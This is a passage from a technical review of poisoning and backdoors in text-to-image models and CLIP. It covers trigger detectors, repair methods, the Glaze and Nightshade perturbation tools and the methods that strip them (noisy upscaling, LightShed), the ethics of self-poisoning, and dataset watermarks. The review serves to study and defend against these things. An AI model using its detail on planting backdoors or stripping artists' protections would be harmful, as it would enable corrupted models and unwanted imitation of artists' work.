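Users of a hosted generator can't see its attention maps, but they can vary a prompt and compare the pictures. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) look for pictures that change too little, because if a trigger forces the model to draw one fixed picture, rewording the rest of the prompt barely changes it. In the tests of Dynamic Attention Analysis, UFID generated 15 variations per prompt and took 47 seconds.

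Many newer attacks replace a single object and leave the rest of the picture free to vary, so UFID misses them or raises false alarms. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the objects in the picture match the prompt. Suppose a backdoor turns dogs into cats, and the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella" with the trigger added. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture, and the program finds that the dog is missing and a cat has appeared. It then removes the umbrella, which the generator drew correctly, from the prompt and generates five new pictures. An accidental mistake usually disappears when the prompt changes, so the program flags the prompt if the cat keeps appearing.

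They tested eight versions of five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a trigger in half the prompts:

| Detector | Needs the model's internals | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | No | 95% | 15% |
| UFID | No | 80% | 49% |
| NaviT2I (reads neuron activations) | Yes | 85% | 9% |
| T2IShield | Yes | 43% | 45% |

BlackMirror's false positive rate varied from zero to 28% between attacks. The paper's text gives a rate below 5% for attacks that replace objects, but its results table lists 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. Without the five extra pictures, the average false positive rate would have been 93%, because generators often add or leave out things. In every attack, as in the earlier tests, the attacker controlled more than the data.

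Guarding against triggers may not require detecting them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found that a slight misspelling often disables a trigger. One poisoned model drew a chow chow for "beautiful car" but a car for "beautful car". In many cases the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. This suggests a test that would flag a prompt if a small misspelling changes the picture too much, the opposite of UFID's test. But Chew, Lu and colleagues used misspellings to prevent attacks, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't detect triggered prompts effectively.

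*PEPPER* (2025) has a language model, GPT-4.1, reword the prompt and add relevant details. Longer prompts alone weaken some attacks, such as EvilEdit, which works on short prompts but fails on long ones. Rewording every prompt requires an extra call to a language model and takes some control away from the user. A service could reword only the prompts that a detector flags, which would make a 15% false positive rate much easier to tolerate than refusing those prompts would.

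### Repairing a CLIP model

The owner of a poisoned CLIP model can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, fine-tune the whole model on 100,000 clean image-text pairs. They add a second objective to CLIP's usual loss, which treats images and texts separately:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

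Here $I_j$ and $\tilde{I}_j$ are the embeddings of an image and an altered copy, such as a rotated one. $T_j$ and $\tilde{T}_j$ are the embeddings of a caption and a reworded version, and the angle brackets stand for similarity. The loss falls when each image's embedding is close to that of its own altered copy and far from those of other images' altered copies. A backdoor depends on a false link between images and text, so learning about each separately should weaken the backdoor.

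The team had poisoned the model with 1,500 of CC3M's 3 million pairs (0.05%). Before the repair, a patch trigger worked 99.9% of the time and a clean-label version 84% of the time. A faint overlay, which worked 99% of the time, illustrates the effect of the repair. In a clean model, a photo and its copy with the overlay have a similarity of 0.80. In the poisoned model this was only 0.19, because the overlay largely determined the embedding. After the repair it was about 0.72. (These similarities are calculated from the distances in the paper.)

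Bansal and colleagues report that the repair erased several kinds of backdoor and maintained accuracy on clean images. But the poisoned models classified only 18% to 19% of ImageNet photos correctly before the repair, so the main experiments can't show how much accuracy a much better model would lose. The team also found that the repair weakened a backdoor they had added, through fine-tuning, to a model pretrained on 400 million pairs.

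An owner who needs CLIP for just one classification task can fine-tune the image encoder on clean labelled images instead. This raised the similarity for the overlay to about 0.65, and Bansal and colleagues say it also removes the backdoor.

The repair needs clean pairs. When the team used the separate objective while training from scratch on the poisoned data, the patch still worked 91% of the time and the overlay 99%. In the patch experiment, accuracy on clean images also fell from 19.1% to 16.6%. The 100,000 pairs used for the repair came from a copy of CC3M that the team assumed to be clean, although Huang and colleagues later found a possible accidental trigger in that dataset.

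Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, try to choose the repair data more carefully. They compare the objects that the poisoned CLIP model recognises in an image with those found by a separate segmentation model. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model doesn't, something in the image may be a trigger. This method found the trigger in 87% to 90% of cases. They then choose more fine-tuning pairs about the affected classes. They aim for a smaller repair set, but their setup still lists 100,000 pairs for a model trained on CC3M, as many as CleanCLIP uses.

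### Training CLIP on data that may be poisoned

Other defences try to stop CLIP from learning the false links during training, so they are useful to developers but not to someone who has only the finished model.

RoCLIP, an early example, compares each image with a random pool of captions and trains on the image paired with the most similar caption. SafeCLIP sorts pairs into safe and risky sets by how well the image and caption match. It still learns from the risky pairs, but treats their images and captions separately, much as CleanCLIP does.

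Both methods rely on a model that is still being trained, so they make mistakes. OTCCLIP, the caption-replacing method by Zhang and colleagues that stopped attacks on a single photo, has a second step to limit the damage from wrong replacements. This step trains the model to align parts of the image with parts of the new caption, giving less weight to parts that don't fit.

These methods can work on poison without a trigger, because they break up any false image-caption pair, whatever its purpose. Clean-label poison should be harder for them to counter. If a banana photo carries a patch, any well-matched caption will still mention bananas, so the model can still learn to link the patch with the word.

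### Poison without a trigger

Detectors for text-to-image models need a difference between prompts that contain a trigger and prompts that don't. Concept poisoning doesn't create one. If a model has learned that "dog" means a cat, every prompt about dogs produces the wrong picture, and no word in it behaves like a trigger. T2IShield detects a trigger when the word's attention map overrides the maps of the other words in the prompt. When Ding and colleagues poisoned "bird", the map for that word was wrong, but it had not overridden the others.

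Learning from normal prompts doesn't solve this. The detector by Li, Liu and colleagues has to learn from prompts run on the suspect model, and if any of those prompts mention dogs, the poisoned behaviour becomes part of the detector's baseline. The same would happen with a logo that appears in response to ordinary prompts.

BlackMirror might do better, since it compares the picture with the request. For "a dog in the snow", it should detect that the dog is missing and that a cat keeps appearing. It might also detect an unwanted logo. But Li, Xu and colleagues tested it only on triggers, and a planted bias would be harder to detect because the pictures still fit their prompts. All three 2026 detectors discussed here are designed for triggers, so none closes this gap.

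A more direct check would be to generate pictures for many common words and compare them with those from an older or independent model. At 3.2 seconds per picture, 20 pictures for each of 1,000 words would take about 18 hours on one graphics card. This should reveal a word that now means something else. For a bias or a logo, it could show that the two models differ, but not whether the difference was deliberate. It would also miss triggers, because nobody can try every possible one.

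### Editing, rolling back and retraining

Once the owner of a poisoned model knows the trigger, they can edit the model to disable it. T2IShield finds the trigger in about 39 seconds by splitting a suspicious prompt in half, generating a picture from each half, and repeating this with whichever half still produces the attacker's picture. An editing method called Refact then changes the text encoder so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Across 16 triggers, this cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%. It also raised the average similarity between pictures generated with and without the trigger from 0.52 to 0.85.

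Another method, UCE, edits the cross-attention weights instead. It reduced attack success to 20%, but the similarity, at 0.53, hardly improved. UCE often stopped the attacker's picture from appearing without restoring the right one, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a repair worked.

Editing is less suitable for concept poisoning. The owner can make a meaningless trigger do nothing, but doing the same to "dog" would stop the model from drawing dogs when asked. She would then have to retrain the model on clean pictures of dogs. General clean training may not be enough, since Nightshade's effect largely survived training on another 200,000 randomly chosen image-caption pairs.

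A developer who has kept older versions of her model can go back to one from before the poisoned update. This removes all the poison the update introduced, including poison she can't identify, but it also discards everything useful the model learned in the update. She has to filter the new data before training on it again, or the poison will return. Rolling back requires knowing roughly when the poison arrived, and it doesn't help if the base model was already poisoned.

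In that case she can retrain from scratch on filtered data. Huang and colleagues did this with CLIP and eliminated most of the backdoors they tested. Retraining a large image generator is far more expensive, and someone who only downloaded the model doesn't have the data and usually doesn't have the money. Her best option is probably to switch to a model from a source she trusts more.

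## Do perturbation tools such as Glaze and Nightshade protect artists' work?

Some artists poison their own pictures before posting them, so the filters that protect developers from poisoned images work against these artists. Glaze, Mist and similar programs are meant to make imitations turn out badly when someone fine-tunes a generator on one artist's pictures to copy the artist's style. They work best if most of those pictures are protected. Nightshade, from the same Chicago group as Glaze, is meant to make unlicensed scraping so costly for developers of base models that they pay for pictures or leave them alone.

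### How Glaze disguises a style

Imitating an artist's style with a text-to-image model takes little effort. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) describes how an imitator downloads about 20 of an artist's works, adds her name to their captions and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model then draws any subject in her style when a prompt contains her name. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared the model.

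Glaze adds a perturbation to each picture. Earlier tools, designed to defeat face recognition, changed all of an image's features. This works poorly against image generators, whose features also describe objects and their positions, so much of the change goes into things the artist doesn't need to hide. Changing only the features that make up a style would avoid this, but nobody can say exactly which ones they are.

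Glaze redraws the picture in another style and uses the result as a target. If an artist has made a realistic charcoal portrait of a fisherman, for example, Glaze creates a version in the style of Van Gogh, which nobody else sees. The two versions differ mainly in style, so moving the features of the original towards those of the redrawn version mostly changes the style. Glaze computes the perturbation with the same formula as Nightshade, which came later, but its target is the redrawn portrait instead of a picture of another subject. Its limit on visible change is also slightly lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.07.

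Glaze chooses the target style at random from styles fairly unlike the artist's own, leaving out the most distant quarter. The artist should use the same target for all her pictures so that they all shift the model in the same direction. If the target is Van Gogh's style, the fine-tuned model links her name to something between her style and his. Shan, Cryan and colleagues argue that even a small shift is enough, because an incoherent blend of two styles is no use to someone who wants a convincing imitation.

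### What the original tests found

The team showed artists original works next to imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. The imitated artists were four living professionals and nine historical painters. The first survey had 1,156 participants, and 151 of them took part in a second one, which covered most of the harder tests.

| Test | Artists who rated the protection successful |
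|---|---|
| No Glaze | 4.6% |
| Glaze on all pictures | 93.3% |
| Glaze on a quarter of the pictures | 87.2% |
| Imitator's model uses a different image encoder | over 90% |
| Commercial imitation service | over 92% |
| Imitator adds noise or compression, then repairs the results | over 85% |
| Imitator trains the model to resist Glaze | over 88% |

These are strong results, but the tool's creators chose the countermeasures. The artists also counted the protection as successful if the imitation was simply ugly, as when adding noise to the protected pictures produced noisy imitations. The test therefore shows only that these countermeasures failed, and a cleaner way of removing the perturbation could do much better.

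More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures altered at the standard strength, and almost a third would accept four times that strength, at which anyone can see the changes. Many saw few alternatives. Of the artists who post their work online, 53% expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI, and more than half of those thought this would seriously harm their careers.

Glaze had 740,000 downloads by June 2023 and, according to VentureBeat, more than 2.3 million by March 2024. The University of Cambridge reported that Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads by mid-2025. These figures don't show how many protected pictures are online.

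### A test by outsiders

Doubts about Glaze arose early. Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, wrote in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed the tool. In late 2023, other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's perturbations. The Glaze team ran the IMPRESS code and, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), reported several limitations, including that the method worked poorly for artists who weren't already famous and that its evaluation relied on automatic scores.

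In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) addressed both objections with a study that used human judges and included five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, a tool originally meant to prevent fake pictures of real people. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts per artist.

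Five people compared each image from a model trained on the protected pictures with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. They judged which looked better and, separately, which matched the artist's style better. They should prefer the image from the protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

Glaze did worse than expected even when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to remove it. Judges preferred the imitation based on Glazed pictures 30% of the time, while the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. The results probably differed because the researchers used an ordinary public fine-tuning script, which was slightly different from the one in the Glaze tests. Artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

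The most effective countermeasure was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image-enlarging model to clean it up. It raised the median preference rate to at least 40% for each of the three tools. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply here. The Glaze team had tested a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of noise, but the enlarging model made the compression artefacts worse.

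Hönig and colleagues also report that choosing the best of four countermeasures for each image always beat imitation from unprotected pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the best image using the judges' own votes. That would push the rate at which judges preferred the chosen images above 50% even if all four countermeasures only matched imitation from unprotected pictures.

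The judges were online workers, not artists, because most of the artists the team approached didn't want to help expose weaknesses in these tools. Professionals might have noticed flaws that the workers missed. But an artist loses commissions if her customers are satisfied with an imitation, and most customers aren't artists either. A bigger limitation is that the study covered only ten artists, and some kept much more protection than others. The tools give an artist no way to check how well protected she is.

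The study is strong evidence that these versions didn't reliably stop a moderately determined imitator. They may still have had some effect, since 40% is below 50%.

### Finding and removing the perturbation

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whether or not it is protected. For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise the perturbations, using examples they made with the public tools. The model estimates the perturbation in a picture and removes it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no unprotected ones. The simple filters tested by the Nightshade team caught about half at best.

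A single LightShed model can recognise several kinds of perturbation, and it also works against Glaze. According to the Glaze Project, the Chicago team's website, Glaze is free but its code is secret, to make attacks harder. Secrecy gives little protection against LightShed, because anyone who can run Glaze can create as many perturbed images as they like.

The reported rates would probably be somewhat worse on a web crawl, where people may have compressed or resized pictures before reposting them. But LightShed outperforms the earlier filters by so much that artists can't rely on Nightshade going undetected.

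*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (December 2025) examined why LightShed works so well. It compared four versions of each of nine pictures: the original, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade and one with both. In LightShed's internal representation, the four versions of a picture stayed close together, but the protected ones differed from the original in a consistent way. The perturbations followed the picture's shapes and textures instead of being random noise, and this regularity made them easier to reconstruct.

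Using both tools made the perturbation more detectable, so artists who combine them for better protection may get the opposite. Nine pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and the analysis explains how LightShed detects perturbations, while other detectors may work differently. The analysis suggests that future tools should use less regular patterns, but these can't be completely random because the changes must stay almost invisible and push the model in a chosen direction.

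### Training around the perturbation

An imitator may not need to clean the pictures thoroughly if he changes how the model learns from them. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the generator unchanged and learns only the embedding of one new word for the object in a few example pictures.

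Many protective perturbations aim to increase the model's error when it estimates the noise in a picture. Researchers found that these perturbations act mainly at the less noisy training steps. At the noisiest steps, the picture has almost disappeared and the model's error is close to zero, so a perturbation can hardly change that error. The perturbations also cover the whole picture, including the background. When a model is taught a new word with clean pictures, it learns the word mostly from the object, but with poisoned pictures it learns just as much from the background.

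Styborski and colleagues tried to counter poisoning by compressing the pictures, training only on the noisier timesteps and ignoring the background. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six kinds of poison and measured how closely the generated objects resembled the real ones. The average similarity was 0.46 with clean pictures and 0.21 with poisoned ones. Compression alone raised the score for poisoned pictures to 0.37, and all three techniques together raised it to 0.46.

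None of the six poisons was Glaze or Nightshade. The closest one, like them, makes the image encoder's output resemble its output for a different picture. Against this poison, avoiding the less noisy steps raised the similarity only from 0.10 to 0.12 by itself, although all three measures together again reached 0.46. The explanation based on training steps may therefore apply less well to Glaze than to other tools.

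The experiments also taught the model to generate objects, whereas Glaze protects styles. An imitator can't ignore the background when the style fills the picture, and brushwork may depend on the less noisy steps that this method leaves out. The study shows that perturbations that look effective under standard training can fail under a slightly different procedure, but someone would have to repeat the study with Glaze to learn how much protection remains.

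### Updates and old pictures

Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 didn't stop their methods. They told the Glaze team about the noisy upscaling attack before publication, and the team responded with version 2.1, which specifically targets it. The latest version, 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards, according to the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

In its reply to the study, the Glaze Project team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on 2.0. The team argued that the method also destroys details of the original art, especially in faces and heavily textured work. However, its first tests used its own implementation of the method, and it later added that the attackers' code produced better images. The team also said that pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces remain more vulnerable, as do styles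 that base models already know well, such as anime. It illustrated the improvement with sample images, which are much weaker evidence than a user study like the one that exposed the problem.

Even a perfect update can't protect a picture that someone has already downloaded. An imitator can keep the picture until somebody finds a way around its protection. Shan, Cryan and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they released Glaze, writing that a future method could make previously protected art vulnerable.

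The team says that artists will apply new versions of the tools to their old pictures and upload them again. This can help when developers download from a list of web addresses, because they will get the new file if it is at the old address, or discard it if they check hashes. But older copies can survive in web archives, on other people's pages and on imitators' computers.

Artists can also dilute their unprotected older work by adding protected new work. Over 40% of surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year, so after a year more than a fifth of their online art could be protected. But an imitator who needs only 20 pictures can still choose the older ones. The 87.2% success rate with a quarter of the pictures protected assumes that the imitator trains on the whole mixture, rather than detecting the protected pictures and leaving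 them out. The one detector the Glaze team tested found only about half of the protected pictures, but LightShed makes that assumption much harder to defend.

### Imperfect protection as a deterrent

The Glaze team and its critics agree that the tools can fail, but disagree about whether they are still useful. The team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. It argues that artists are losing work now, so even temporary protection helps. *My Art My Choice* (2023) makes the same case for a similar tool, presenting it as an interim measure until regulation catches up.

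The comparison with a virus scanner works for people who use whatever software is at hand and give up if the result looks bad. It works less well over time, because updating a virus scanner protects the computer from then on, while updating Glaze can't protect copies of the art that others already have. Once somebody releases a program that removes the protection, removing it also becomes easy for everyone.

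Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tools will post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and so end up worse off than with no protection. The Glaze Project tells users that the tool isn't a permanent solution, but it also says on the same page that compression, smoothing and added noise don't break it. Hönig and colleagues, however, found that adding noise substantially weakened the protection. Artists who post only because they think Glaze makes it safe are therefore taking a risk they may not understand, while those who would post anyway lose little by using it besides some image quality.

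### Is a detected picture a protected picture?

Defenders of these tools also reply that detection can serve the artist. If a developer recognises a Nightshade picture and throws it away, the model doesn't learn from it, which is what the artist wanted. On this view, a perfect detector would turn Nightshade into an opt-out label that stays with the picture wherever people copy it.

The argument is sound if the developer discards the picture. Someone building a base model from hundreds of millions of images has little reason to keep a few suspicious ones, since they might still contain traces of poison after cleaning. But cheap detection weakens the deterrent. If one extra filter removes nearly all the poison, scraping without permission costs hardly more than before, so developers have no new reason to pay anyone, even though the artist's own pictures stay out of the model.

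Removing the perturbations defeats the purpose of both Glaze and Nightshade. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed makes the pictures usable for training again. LightShed estimates the perturbation as part of its normal operation, so a developer can clean a detected picture with little extra work and keep it. Companies may not always cooperate with safeguards for artists, according to LightShed's project page. Perturbations were supposed to work without such cooperation, but once developers can easily remove them, they depend on it as much as a written opt-out does.

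The argument fails for Glaze because an imitator wants one particular artist's pictures and can't replace them with someone else's. If all of them are protected, discarding them would leave him with nothing to train on, so he has a strong reason to clean them instead.

### Is it lawful or justified to poison one's own pictures?

There seems to be no court ruling on whether artists may post poisoned versions of their own work. Supporters of the practice can point out that artists change only their own work, and that the poison affects only people who train on it. A developer who asks first can get a clean copy. In the Glaze survey, many artists objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking their work without permission or payment.

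The law may also offer artists little help against imitation. The University of Cambridge notes that copyright protects a specific expression and not a style, which limits what even a large studio can do about pictures that resemble its films. Supporters of these tools see this gap as a reason for artists to protect themselves. An opponent could reply that if imitating a style is legal, artists have no right to sabotage it.

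The most serious objection to data poisoning is the harm to people who didn't scrape anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes it as both a protest and a real security concern, with a high risk of collateral damage. The harm reaches people who type "dog" into a poisoned generator. If an artist agreed to let a model learn her style, the model's version of it could also get worse because somebody poisoned a related style. Poisoned images affect researchers who use public datasets as well as companies that ignore artists' wishes.

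This objection applies much more to Nightshade than to Glaze. Glaze is meant to spoil imitations of the artist who uses it, so it mainly affects people who chose to train on her pictures. Nightshade deliberately changes what a model draws in response to words that everyone uses. Its supporters can answer that a deterrent has to threaten some damage, and that developers can avoid it by training only on pictures they have permission to use. That is a reasonable answer to a company that knowingly scrapes pictures, but it doesn't help the company's users.

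The case is weaker still for people who want to make AI models useless in general, which is the aim of the movement TechRadar describes. They aren't protecting particular works, so they can't argue that developers could avoid the harm by leaving those works alone. An artist who only wants to be left out of training sets could reduce the risk to others by saying publicly that her pictures are poisoned. Careful developers would then know to skip them, although less scrupulous ones would also learn which pictures to clean.

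## How can an owner mark images so that training on them leaves a trace?

An artist who can't stop companies from training on her pictures can still try to collect evidence that they did. A dataset watermark is a harmless poison made for this purpose. She alters her pictures slightly before publishing them, so that a model trained on them learns a behaviour that other models lack, and later she tests a suspect model for that behaviour. The mark has to survive training, and a model that wasn't trained on her pictures must almost never test positive.

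Unlike Glaze, a dataset watermark should leave the pictures usable for a developer who has permission to train on them. It also differs from the watermarks that companies use on their own generators. Some companies add a hidden mark to every generated picture so that people can recognise it as AI-made. A company can also mark the generator itself, for example by training it to draw a certain picture for a secret prompt, so that it can recognise stolen copies. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this model ownership verification, as opposed to dataset ownership verification. A company that marks its own model controls the training and can strengthen the mark until it works, whereas an artist controls only her pictures and doesn't know what model will train on them or what other pictures the developer will add.

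The ordinary hidden watermarks that help owners find copies of a photo usually leave no trace in a trained classifier. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model doesn't learn such a watermark unless it helps tell classes apart. A dataset watermark therefore has to be useful for classification.

### A secret direction

Sablayrolles and colleagues designed such a mark for image classifiers and named it after the radioactive tracers used in medicine. A classifier turns each picture *x* into a list of features φ(*x*) and has a list of weights *w* for each class. The better the features line up with the weights for "dog", the higher the picture's dog score. For each class, the owner picks a secret random direction *u* in the space of features. She then looks for an altered picture $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

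$$-\big(\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\big)^{T}u \;+\; \lambda_1\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert \phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\rVert$$

The first term rewards moving the features along *u*. The other two keep the pixels and the features close to the original, and no colour value can change by more than a fixed limit. The captions or labels stay correct.

If the marked dog pictures all lie a little further along *u* than other pictures, *u* becomes a useful clue for recognising dogs in the training data, and the dog weights turn slightly towards it. The owner tests for this by computing the cosine of the angle between *u* and *w*. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the cosine should be close to zero if the classifier never saw her marks. The probability of reaching a value τ or more by chance is

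$$P(\cos \geq \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - I_{\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where *d* is the number of features and *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistics software can compute. This distribution has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/*d*. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 is 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The normal approximation gives a chance probability of about 3 in a million, and the exact formula about 2.5 in a million.

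The probability in this test depends only on the owner's random choice of direction. It therefore holds for any classifier that wasn't trained on the marked images, and she doesn't need to train comparison models to estimate how often she would accuse someone wrongly. She does have to show that she chose the direction beforehand, because anyone can find a direction that fits a finished classifier. She could prove when she chose it by depositing the direction with a third party before publishing the images.

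Each class has its own direction and gives a probability *p*. Fisher's method combines these probabilities into one number, $-2\sum \log p_i$, which has a known distribution if the model was not trained on the marked images. A probability of 0.1 for one class would prove nothing, but ten such classes give a combined probability of about 0.0008.

A developer who trains a new network gets features that don't correspond to those the owner used to make the marks. To align the two sets, Sablayrolles and colleagues run some unmarked pictures through both networks and find the linear map that best translates the new features into the old ones. Then they compare the translated weights with the secret directions.

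They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet with different shares of marked pictures.

| Share marked | Number of images | Chance probability | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,800 | 1 in 70,000 | −0.1 |
| 2% | 25,600 | 1 in 4 trillion | −0.7 |
| 5% | 64,000 | below $10^{-48}$ | −0.3 |
| 10% | 128,000 | below $10^{-150}$ | −0.5 |

For two published classifiers that had not been trained on marked pictures, the test gave probabilities of 15% and 51%, neither low enough to suggest that they had. The marks could also be detected in models with other architectures, although the evidence was weaker for VGG-16, an older network, with a probability of about 1 in 140 when 1% of the pictures were marked. Random cropping during training made the mark stronger. Without cropping, the test with 1% of the pictures marked gave a probability of 22%, which is not evidence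 of marking. On Places205, a dataset of scenes, the owner needed to mark 10% of the pictures to reach a probability of 1 in 2,000.

These results require access to the classifier's weights. If the owner can only see its outputs, she can check whether it makes smaller errors on marked pictures than on unmarked ones. This worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked. If the service returns a probability for every class, she can train a copy to imitate the classifier and examine the copy's weights, which worked nearly as well as examining the original's.

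Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried an ordinary backdoor as a watermark, blending a visible noise pattern into the pictures of one class. The trained model was more confident on pictures with the pattern about 90% of the time, but other random noise had the same effect, so such a test can't show that the developer used a particular owner's pictures.

A developer who suspects that the secret direction exists could probably find it by analysing the features of the training pictures. Sablayrolles and colleagues left that problem to later work.

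### Hard pictures as bait

An owner who can only send pictures to a classifier and see its outputs can use a different kind of mark. *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) borrows the idea from computer security, where a company may plant a fake customer record in its database and watch for anyone using it.

A hospital may want to know whether a company trained a diagnostic model on its X-rays. Most X-rays are little use as evidence, because a good model classifies clear cases confidently whether or not it trained on them. The hospital can train its own model, find the X-rays that this model struggles to learn, and change their pixels slightly to make them even harder. If the company's model classifies these X-rays correctly with high confidence, it probably trained on them.

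The labels stay correct, so an authorised user's model doesn't misclassify images that carry a trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including medical and satellite images. They report that the altered images distinguished models trained on the owner's data from models that weren't much better than randomly chosen images did, and that the method still worked when the suspect model had a different architecture from the owner's.

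The method is weaker at estimating how often it makes false accusations. It involves no secret random choice from which to calculate that rate, so the owner has to compare the suspect model with models that she knows never trained on her pictures. The estimate is reliable only if those models resemble the suspect closely enough. The test also doesn't carry over directly to image generators, because they don't take in a picture and return a label.

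### Marks that show up in generated pictures

The pictures a generator produces can carry an owner's mark, even though the generator has no weights for "dog" that she could compare with a secret direction. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) warps each picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched a little in places. People hardly notice the warp, but a network can learn to recognise it. The owner trains a small classifier to tell her warped pictures from the originals and publishes only the warped ones. She can later run the classifier on pictures from a suspect generator without access to its weights.

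By default she generates 50 pictures, using prompts taken from her own captions. Let α be the share that the classifier flags as warped and β its false positive rate on real, unwarped pictures. She concludes that the developer used her data if

$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(\alpha-\beta-\tau) \;>\; t\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where *N* is the number of generated pictures, τ is a safety margin of 5 percentage points, and *t* is the usual cut-off for a significance level of 5%, about 1.68 here. If the classifier never flags real unwarped pictures, α has to exceed 13.1%, so seven flagged pictures out of 50 are enough.

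Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 in nine setups, each with 20 models trained on warped pictures and 20 trained on unwarped ones. The test classified all 360 models correctly. On average, it flagged 91.2% of the pictures generated by the models trained on warped pictures and 5.1% of those generated by the other models.

This shows a large difference, but it is weaker evidence about false accusations than a perfect score suggests. The 20 models in each group differed only in their random seeds, whereas real suspects would differ in design, training data and much else. If an innocent generator's pictures each have a 5% chance of being flagged, seven or more out of 50 will be flagged about 1% of the time. Generating more pictures wouldn't help with the default settings, because with 1,000 pictures the threshold falls to about 6%, close to the average for innocent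 models. An owner who wants stronger evidence also has to raise the safety margin.

In one version of the mark, the owner changes only the pictures. In the other, she also adds a meaningless word, "tq", to the captions of the warped pictures, so the model learns to produce the warp only when the word appears in a prompt. She later uses the word in her own prompts. The table shows the share of generated pictures that the classifier flagged when Wang, Chen and colleagues warped only part of a Pokémon dataset.

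| Share of training pictures warped | Pictures only | With the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

Without the trigger word, the owner has to warp at least a fifth of the training pictures, and even then the result only just passes the threshold. With the word, warping 2% of them, or about 17 of the 833 pictures, is plenty because, as with other backdoors, nothing in the rest of the dataset contradicts the trigger. But a developer who writes new captions for the pictures removes the word without knowing about it, and then only the weaker version, which doesn't use the word, still works.

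The weaker version did better when the owner's pictures showed a different subject from the rest of the training set. In one experiment, the test made no errors even though only 25% of the training pictures came from the owner. The rest came from other sources and showed different species of birds. The test probably worked because the owner's prompts describe her own birds, and nearly every training picture of those birds was warped. An artist whose name appears in the captions might benefit in the same way.

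### Hiding a message

A warp can show that a developer used marked pictures, but not whose pictures they were if several owners use the same kind of mark. *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead hides a short message of 8 to 32 bits, which could serve as an owner's ID number.

HMARK adds the message in the narrowest layer of a diffusion network, where changes affect things like a person's apparent age or make-up more than individual pixels. An encoder turns the message into a shift $\Delta_h$ of that layer's values, and the marked picture is approximately

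$$x_{wm} \approx x + B(x)\,\Delta_h$$

where *B*(*x*) describes how a change in the layer alters the pixels of picture *x*. The pixel changes differ from picture to picture, but $\Delta_h$ is the same for all pictures with the same message. The whole collection therefore shifts slightly in one direction, and a generator that learns to imitate the collection should learn the shift too. A decoder, which the team trained together with the encoder on 100,000 generated faces, looks at a picture, decides whether it carries a mark and reads the message.

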